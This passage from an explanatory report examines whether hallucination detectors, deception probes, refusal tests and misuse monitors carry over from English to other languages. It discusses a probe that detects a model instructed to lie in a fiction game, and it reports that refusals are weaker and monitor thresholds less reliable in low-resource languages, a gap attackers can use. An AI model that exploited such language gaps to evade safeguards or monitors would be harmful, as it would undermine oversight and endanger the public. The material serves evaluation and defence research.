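They mostly report the base-10 logarithm of this ratio. For Llama 70B on capitals, accuracy fell from 86 in English to 31 in Urdu, and the same-language AUROC fell from 80 to 71. The ratio of these drops is 55 / 9, or 6.1, and its logarithm is 0.79.

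A ratio above 1 is weaker evidence of a robust detector than it seems, because accuracy can fall to 0, while a detector is no better than chance at an AUROC of 50. If the Urdu detector had dropped to that level, the ratio would still be 55 / 30, or 1.8.

The largest ratios also depend on tiny changes in AUROC. Mistral 24B has a ratio of 51 on Bengali capitals because its accuracy fell by 51 points while its AUROC changed by one point, from 76 to 77. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, AUROC instead fell from 74.2 to 73.7, which would double the ratio.

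Measuring both losses from chance makes the comparison fairer. On questions about capitals in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the models lost 58% to 66% of their English accuracy, while same-language detectors lost less, 17% to 31% of their advantage over chance. But on humanities questions in Bengali, where guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, the models and the detectors both lost 59% of their advantage over chance.

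### Whether wrong answers become easier to detect

A detector's accuracy can rise just because the model gets more answers wrong, which isn't true of its AUROC. The trained detector was 96% accurate on the Bengali questions, but Mistral 7B named the right country for only 5% of them, so a detector that always answered "wrong" would have been 95% accurate.

Detection can still become easier if the model's mistakes concentrate on certain kinds of question. Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but not in the other three languages. In this invented example, a model answers 40 questions about famous places and 60 about obscure ones:

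| Places | English: right | English: wrong | Hindi: right | Hindi: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 0 | 28 | 12 |
| Obscure | 36 | 24 | 3 | 57 |

A hypothetical detector based only on whether a place is famous, ignoring the answer, would have an AUROC of 0.76 in English and 0.86 in Hindi, even though the model's accuracy drops from 76% to 31%. A classifier given only the question would show how much of the real detectors' success comes from this shortcut, but the study has no such control.

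Datta and colleagues suggest a different reason for the detectors' stability. A detector chooses between the same two labels in every language, while the model chooses from a large vocabulary of unfamiliar tokens. They show that the models' next-token probabilities are more spread out in the low-resource languages, while the detectors' probabilities stay about equally concentrated. The detectors are therefore similarly confident in each language, but this doesn't show that they are similarly accurate.

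### English-trained and multilingual detectors

On capitals, English-trained detectors lost 16% to 33% of their AUROC when they used activations and 22% to 35% when they used attention outputs. These losses left the scores in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu close to chance, so a new threshold wouldn't help.

The team explains the failure with an example in which wrong answers score around −5 in English and right ones around 5, while in Urdu wrong answers score around 10 and right ones around −10. The scores separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly in both languages, but a rule learned in English gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong, so AUROC would be close to 0. But the observed values are near 0.5, which suggests that what the detector learned in English is mostly unrelated to correctness in Urdu, rather than reversed.

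A shortage of training text doesn't explain the failure either. When the task was to name the country a place is in, a detector trained on German scored 0.90 in German. A detector trained on English scored only 0.57 on the same German test, slightly below its score in Hindi (0.60).

Transfer worked much better on Global MMLU. On humanities questions, English-trained detectors were only 0.02 to 0.04 behind same-language ones. A likely reason is that the prompt asks for a letter from A to D in every language, and the detector uses the activations at the first token of the answer, which is that letter. On the factual tasks, the first token belongs to a word in the target language. The detectors also use the last layer, whose activations may be especially language-specific because the model predicts the next token from them. Averaging over the first ten tokens of the answer did not fix the poor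 transfer, but those activations also came from the last layer.

Multilingual training brought the scores on capitals back to within 0.02 of the same-language ones, so one detector could work for all five languages. But the training data included as many examples from the target language as the same-language detector had, so this is not evidence that examples from other languages help. A better test would leave out the target language, for example by training on English, German, Hindi and Bengali and testing on Urdu. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in speech but use different scripts, so the result would also show how much the script matters.

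A developer with no labelled examples in the target language may do better without a trained detector. On capitals, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.61 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, slightly above the English-trained detectors. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.65 to 0.67, but it may be unreliable, because its AUROC for Mistral 7B on capitals in English was 0.71 with 20 sampled answers but averaged 0.58 across tests with 10, 15 and 20 answers.

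### A deception probe with a perfect score

By contrast, Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift* that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and facts about capital cities. The probe was a logistic regression trained on each activation's cosine similarities to the activations of 48 neutral English prompts.

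Nyoma got the model to lie by telling it to play a fiction game in which the true answer is wrong. The honest examples were short, direct questions. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by recognising the instruction to play a game, which keeps its meaning in translation. Nyoma acknowledges this problem for an English test in which the probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history.

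Nyoma also added neutral filler to the honest prompts, lengthening them from about 43 to 73 tokens to match the lying prompts. The scores stayed at 1.000 in all four languages. This rules out a probe that only detects long prompts, but the filler contains no game, so the probe could still be detecting the game in the lying prompts. The filler may also have side effects. In a separate test of transfer between models, the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, a Microsoft model, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 when the filler was added.

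Better evidence comes from changing how the model is told to lie. When the probe was trained on the fiction game and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse, AUROC within the same model family averaged 0.873. The probe therefore detects more than the exact wording of the fiction game, although both games tell the model to mislead someone. Nyoma did not change the game and the language at the same time.

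The result is also weak evidence about low-resource languages, since all four languages have plenty of training text. Russian is highly inflected, so rich inflection alone did not make the probe fail. Because the model was instructed to lie, the test doesn't show whether a probe would detect a lie that a model tells for its own purposes.

### French, Bangla and Amharic

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, tested a more elaborate hallucination detector on two English question sets and their machine translations. Instead of raw activations, it uses summaries of them across the model's layers, such as their size and spread, along with the model's next-token probabilities. These are the AUROC figures for Mistral 7B:

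| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA | Best earlier detector on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.813 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.876 | 0.692 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.541 |

Alvi and colleagues class Bengali, also called Bangla, as medium-resource. The new detector lost 22% of its advantage over chance in Bengali on TriviaQA. With a model of the same family and size, Datta and colleagues' same-language detectors lost 25% on Bengali capitals. The loss in Amharic was 47%, so the stability found in Bengali may not extend to languages with even less text.

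On TriviaQA, every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The detector therefore can't succeed by recognising hard questions, and the share of wrong answers is the same in every language. But the model under study wrote neither answer. The right ones came from the dataset and the wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so the detector may partly rely on differences in style. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated both, which could make the two styles more alike and lower the scores outside English even if the model recognised falsehoods equally well in every language.

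Alvi and colleagues present the results as transfer between languages but don't say whether they trained the detector on English alone or also on translated examples, so the Amharic score could come from any of the three arrangements. If the training data did include translations, versions of the same question may have appeared in both the training and test data.

### An experiment that could settle the conflict

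English-trained probes failed in other languages for Datta and colleagues but succeeded for Nyoma. Both studies tested German, so the choice of languages can't fully explain the difference. On facts, AUROC was 0.57 to 0.67 for Datta and colleagues and 1.000 for Nyoma. Datta and colleagues probed for hallucination and Nyoma for deception, and a model that makes an honest mistake may have no true answer to suppress. The hallucination probes used the last layer, while the deception probes used one about two thirds of the way through the model. Bürger and colleagues, who also found transfer to German, used an early-to-middle layer. The deception study's honest prompts were also easy to tell apart from its deceptive ones, because they contained no game.

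One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask one model about capital cities in English, German, Hindi and Amharic, and native speakers would check the questions and answers. The researchers would collect true answers to plain questions, honest mistakes on plain questions, lies told in a fiction game, and true answers given in an equally long fiction game. The last group would serve as hard negatives for the deception probe. For the hallucination detector, they would choose right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

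They would then train English probes for mistakes and for lies at a middle layer and at the last layer, and test them in the other three languages. If true answers in the game scored as high as lies, the deception probe would be detecting the game rather than the lies. If both probes transferred from the middle layer but not from the last, the choice of layer would explain the hallucination result. If only the deception probe transferred, even against the hard negatives, the model would represent lies more similarly across languages than it does mistakes. As with probes for harmful requests, the researchers would also need probes trained in Amharic to interpret a failed transfer to that language.

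## What a safety evaluation run only in English can establish

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a document they release with a model. Its claims tend to be about the model in general, for example that it refuses harmful requests, even if the evidence comes from one language. An English test supports some of these claims in every language and others only in English.

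| Claim | What an English result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous capability | The claim itself, because people can translate their questions and the answers | How much the model helps people who work in another language |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | That other languages are unlikely to do better, if English is the model's strongest language and refusals did not lower its score | Knowledge that the model can use only in another language |
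| The model refuses harmful requests | Its refusal rate for English requests like those in the test | Its refusal rate in other languages, which may be much lower |
| The model behaves honestly | Its honesty in English under the kinds of pressure in the test | Whether it gives true answers in other languages when it knows them |
| A monitor detects misuse | Its detection and false-alarm rates in English at one threshold | Both rates in other languages, even if it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones |

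Frontier capability assessments address the first two claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in its overview *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that they aim to find out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping people develop weapons. One success in English is enough to show that a capability exists. A claim that a model lacks a capability covers every way of using the model, so evaluators need a reason to think that the languages they did not test would give no better results.

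Honesty results from English are harder to apply to other languages because honesty depends on what the model can recall. Datta and colleagues found that a model may recall a fact in English but not in Hindi, so a wrong answer in Hindi can be a mistake rather than a lie. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model can recall in each language before calling a false answer dishonest.

### The case for testing only in English

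The best argument for English-only testing is that English is usually a model's strongest language. Let C(L) be the model's ability at a dangerous task in language L, and let T be the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. If no language does better than English, and the English result is below T, then every other language is below T too:

C(L) ≤ C(English) < T

Results from ordinary benchmarks mostly fit this assumption, including those from the repaired MGSM problems and the puzzles by Jain and colleagues. The argument requires only that models perform no better in any other language than in English, so equal performance would also satisfy it.

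Tests of dangerous capabilities also depend on expert judgment and human comparison scores, which are easier to get in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a virology test with images on which experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A Telugu version of the test would need a new comparison score from virologists who work in Telugu.

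Experts can disagree widely even when they work in the same language. Anthropic asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical or biological attack. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. If the members of such a small panel had also worked in different languages, nobody could have told whether a low rating came from the language or the rater.

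Translation errors are especially misleading in a capability test because they make a dangerous model look harmless. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. If a translation had invalidated 2% of the task, the score would have been about 0.79 (0.81 × 0.98), below that threshold.

Multilingual testing also carries a security risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) warns that test questions can contain dangerous technical details. Every translator, translation service and annotation platform that handles the questions is another possible source of leaks.

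These are good reasons to start in English and to do the most detailed capability testing there. If a developer removes a model's safeguards and finds that it is still far from dangerous in English, that result is also some evidence about its capabilities in every other language.

### Where the upper bound fails

The bound applies to what a model can do, but its willingness to do it can change in the opposite direction. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The governments' joint exercise aimed to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In that exercise, acceptable answers were slightly less common in most other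 languages than in English.

The section on behavioural tests gave the formula harm rate = *u* × *c* × *k*. English tests give values close to the maximum for *u* (understanding) and *k* (competence), but *c* (compliance) may be higher in another language. Because *u* and *c* can't exceed 1, the harm rate in any language is at most *k* in that language. If English is a model's strongest language, and it gives a competent answer in English only 2% of the time when it tries to help, its harm rate can't exceed 2% in any language, even if it never refuses. If *k* in English is 90%, the limit is 90%, which is too high to be reassuring.

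English-only tests can therefore establish that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, but not that refusals and monitors make a capable model safe. Anthropic makes both kinds of claim about Mythos 5.1. It concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the upper-bound argument could extend this conclusion to other languages. But it treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and relies on safeguards such as automated classifiers and access controls to keep the risk low. The claim that these safeguards keep the risk low requires evidence that the classifiers work in the languages attackers might use.

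A developer also can't assume that a threshold set in English for a classifier or other monitor will work in another language, such as Amharic. Researchers disagree about whether a new threshold is enough to make harmfulness probes work in low-resource languages.

Refusals can also make the bound too low. Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier version of the model without safety training, because refusals had lowered the scores. Even that version refused or performed poorly on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. If a developer tested only the safety-trained version, and only in English, the score could be lower than users would get in a language where the model refuses less often.

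The bound could also fail if a model can use some knowledge only in the language in which it learned it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only assessments may understate what a model can provide when the relevant knowledge is mainly available in other languages, but it gives no example or measurement. The warning is plausible, because a model that can't use some of its English knowledge when answering in Hindi could also be unable to use something it learned from Korean text when answering in English.

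In this invented example, a model answers 100 technical questions in both languages:

| | Korean: right | Korean: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: right | 47 | 23 | 70 |
| English: wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The model does better in English, with 70 correct answers to 55 in the other language. But it answers 78 questions correctly in at least one of the two, so the English score understates what a bilingual user could get from it. Some of the eight extra answers might be lucky guesses, so evaluators would need to ask the English questions twice and count those the model gets right only the second time.

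A test can also measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's results. Anthropic's experts gave a 0 if the model provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. That baseline depends on the language, because a subject may have many textbooks in English and none in Swahili. Suppose English speakers score 40 on a task without the model and 60 with it, while people who read only Swahili score 10 without it and 45 with it. Uplift is then 20 points in English and 35 in Swahili, even though the English speakers score higher with the model.

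The Swahili baseline of 10 may be unrealistically low, since people can use machine translation to read English textbooks. A fair comparison would give them translation tools in both conditions. Even so, an upper bound on a model's ability does not limit how much uplift it can provide.

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Forum's brief, published in July 2026, deals with evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks. It suggests dividing languages into three tiers, because nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth:

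- High-priority languages would get the fullest coverage. Evaluators would choose them by their number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse a model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
- A second group of languages would get basic coverage.
- Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety testing and some targeted research.

This plan gives the least attention to the languages in which refusals may be weakest. The Forum partly addresses this by recommending that tests of whether attackers can bypass safeguards cover more languages than other tests, since an attacker can use a language with few ordinary users.

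The Forum also recommends building tests from the start with native speakers instead of relying on translated English benchmarks. For these subjects, the people who write and grade the tests need native-level command of the language and expertise in a field such as biology or computer security, and few people have both. Export-control laws may further restrict who can see the questions.

Local conditions can change what counts as a dangerous answer. In a country with weak controls on biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere might give real help to an attacker. Evaluators using a word-for-word translation of an English grading guide would miss this difference. To measure uplift, the Forum wants evaluators to establish what people could find through web searches and reference works in the target language.

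Another recommendation is to test the model separately from the finished product. A product may combine a model with a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, so a harmful answer in Hindi could mean that the model complies too readily, the classifier missed the request, or both. Separate tests help show which one needs fixing, since retraining the model to refuse would not fix the classifier.

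The Forum advises developers to validate automated graders separately for each language and cultural context. It also recommends reporting results by language (and dialect or script where relevant), type of harm and testing method, along with how often raters disagreed, instead of a single overall score. It recommends keeping test sets private and replacing them regularly to reduce the chance that a model has been trained on the answers. Translating a leaked English test doesn't make it new, because a model may recognise the questions in another language.

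These recommendations fit the evidence from graders and translated benchmarks, but they describe emerging practice, not experimental results. The Forum doesn't specify which languages belong in each tier, how many prompts each language needs or how closely a grader must agree with people, so two developers could both follow the brief and produce results that can't be compared.

### Which languages developers report

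Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, lists the languages used in one important group of tests. The company sent the model single requests, some harmful and some harmless, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, covering 16 policy areas. These languages use six scripts, and some, such as Russian, are highly inflected, but none has as little training text as Amharic or Yoruba.

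Anthropic reports one figure for all seven languages together. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). On the company's own website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. If each language had the same number of prompts, these averages limit how bad the worst language could be. With perfect results in the other six, the rate in the seventh would be:

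without a system prompt: 7 × 94.67 − 6 × 100 = 62.7%

on the website: 7 × 99.53 − 6 × 100 = 96.7%

The second average is reassuring for all seven languages. The first is compatible with a serious weakness in one of them, though nothing in the card suggests there is one. Neither average is evidence about Swahili.

Without a system prompt, the model refused none of the harmless requests, and on the website it refused 0.34% of them. It therefore probably did not achieve its harmless-response rates by refusing everything in some languages.

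Anthropic does not state the language of its multi-turn test conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards harm. It also gives no language for its expert trials on chemical and biological weapons, its automated virology tasks, or the more than 6,700 prompts from a company called 10a Labs that were part of the outside testing of cyber safeguards. The card does include two multilingual knowledge tests, GMMLU and MILU. These can show how well a model answers exam questions in other languages, but they do not test dangerous capabilities.

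The seven-language result may not hold for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a slightly lower harmless-response rate on harmful-request tests than for Opus 5, but its summary of those tests doesn't name the languages. Anthropic released another model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) claims in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to make a model misbehave. The claim does not specify a language, so it is unclear whether it covers Hindi or Swahili.

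The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the robustness of safeguards, but no heading in those sections mentions languages. Google has since announced a model that Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calls the company's strongest. OpenAI's claims and Google's headings do not show which languages the companies used to test for dangerous capabilities, so they are not evidence that either company tested only in English.

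It is also unclear whether regulations such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice require safety tests in languages other than English. Anthropic says its compliance framework addresses the code and a California law on frontier AI, but its description of the framework doesn't mention test languages.

### How to validate a test in a new language

Suppose a developer has an English test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, an automated grader for the answers, and a monitor that flags dangerous requests. To use it in Swahili, the developer could take these steps:

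1. Have native speakers review every prompt. They should first read the Swahili without the English and write down what it asks for, because someone who has seen the original may read its meaning into a poor translation. At least one reviewer should know the subject. Reviewers can also add prompts about local dangers, which the developer should translate into English to keep the comparison fair.

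2. Compare the results with an outside criterion. Native-speaking testers could try to get harmful answers in their own words. If the model refuses 95% of the test prompts but the testers regularly succeed with ordinary requests, the test is missing something. Asking the model to summarise each request, as Nawal and colleagues did, would also show whether it refuses dangerous requests or merely fails to understand them.

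3. Include hard negatives written in Swahili. These should not depend on English puns or idioms. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 85% of hard negatives is probably reacting to the subject rather than the harm. The developer also needs the English figures for comparison.

4. Audit the grader. Native speakers should judge samples of the answers that the grader passed and of those it flagged, without seeing its verdicts. They need separate labels for refusals, irrelevant answers and incoherent ones. The developer can then correct the harm rate using the grader's error rates in Swahili.

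5. Reset the monitor's threshold on one set of Swahili prompts and test it on another. The first set has to be large enough for the false-alarm rate the developer wants. With 100 harmless prompts, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms depends on a single prompt. With 1,000, it depends on ten.

6. Measure how much the result changes when the language stays the same. The developer can reword the English prompts and run them again. If the refusal rate is 90% on the original English, 87% on the reworded English and 78% in Swahili, rewording alone might account for 3 of the 12 points between English and Swahili.

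The number of prompts limits what any of these comparisons can show. For a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, an approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a refusal rate of 90%, the margin is 5.9 percentage points for 100 prompts and 2.6 points for 500. Five times as many prompts make the estimate only about 2.2 times as precise, because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*. The formula breaks down near 100%, where it gives a margin of zero if a model refuses everything. The Wilson method, a standard alternative, gives more sensible ranges:

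| Observed refusal rate | 95% interval, 100 prompts | 95% interval, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% | 97.7% to 99.6% |
| 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% |

A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test could still answer more than 3% of similar requests. Confidence intervals for the refusal rate account only for chance in the selection of test prompts. They don't account for grading errors, bad translations or the possibility that attackers will write very different prompts.

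Comparing two languages adds uncertainty. If a model refuses 90 of 100 English requests and 80 of 100 unrelated Swahili ones, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of 9.8 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Using translations of the same requests usually reduces the margin. If the model refuses 12 of 100 translated requests only in English and 2 only in Swahili, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin falls to 7.1. With 500 translated requests and the same proportions, it falls to 3.2.

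A developer who splits 500 prompts evenly across seven languages has only about 71 in each. At a refusal rate of 90%, the margin of error for a single language is 7 points, so the developer could easily miss a language in which the model refuses 5 points less often than in the others.
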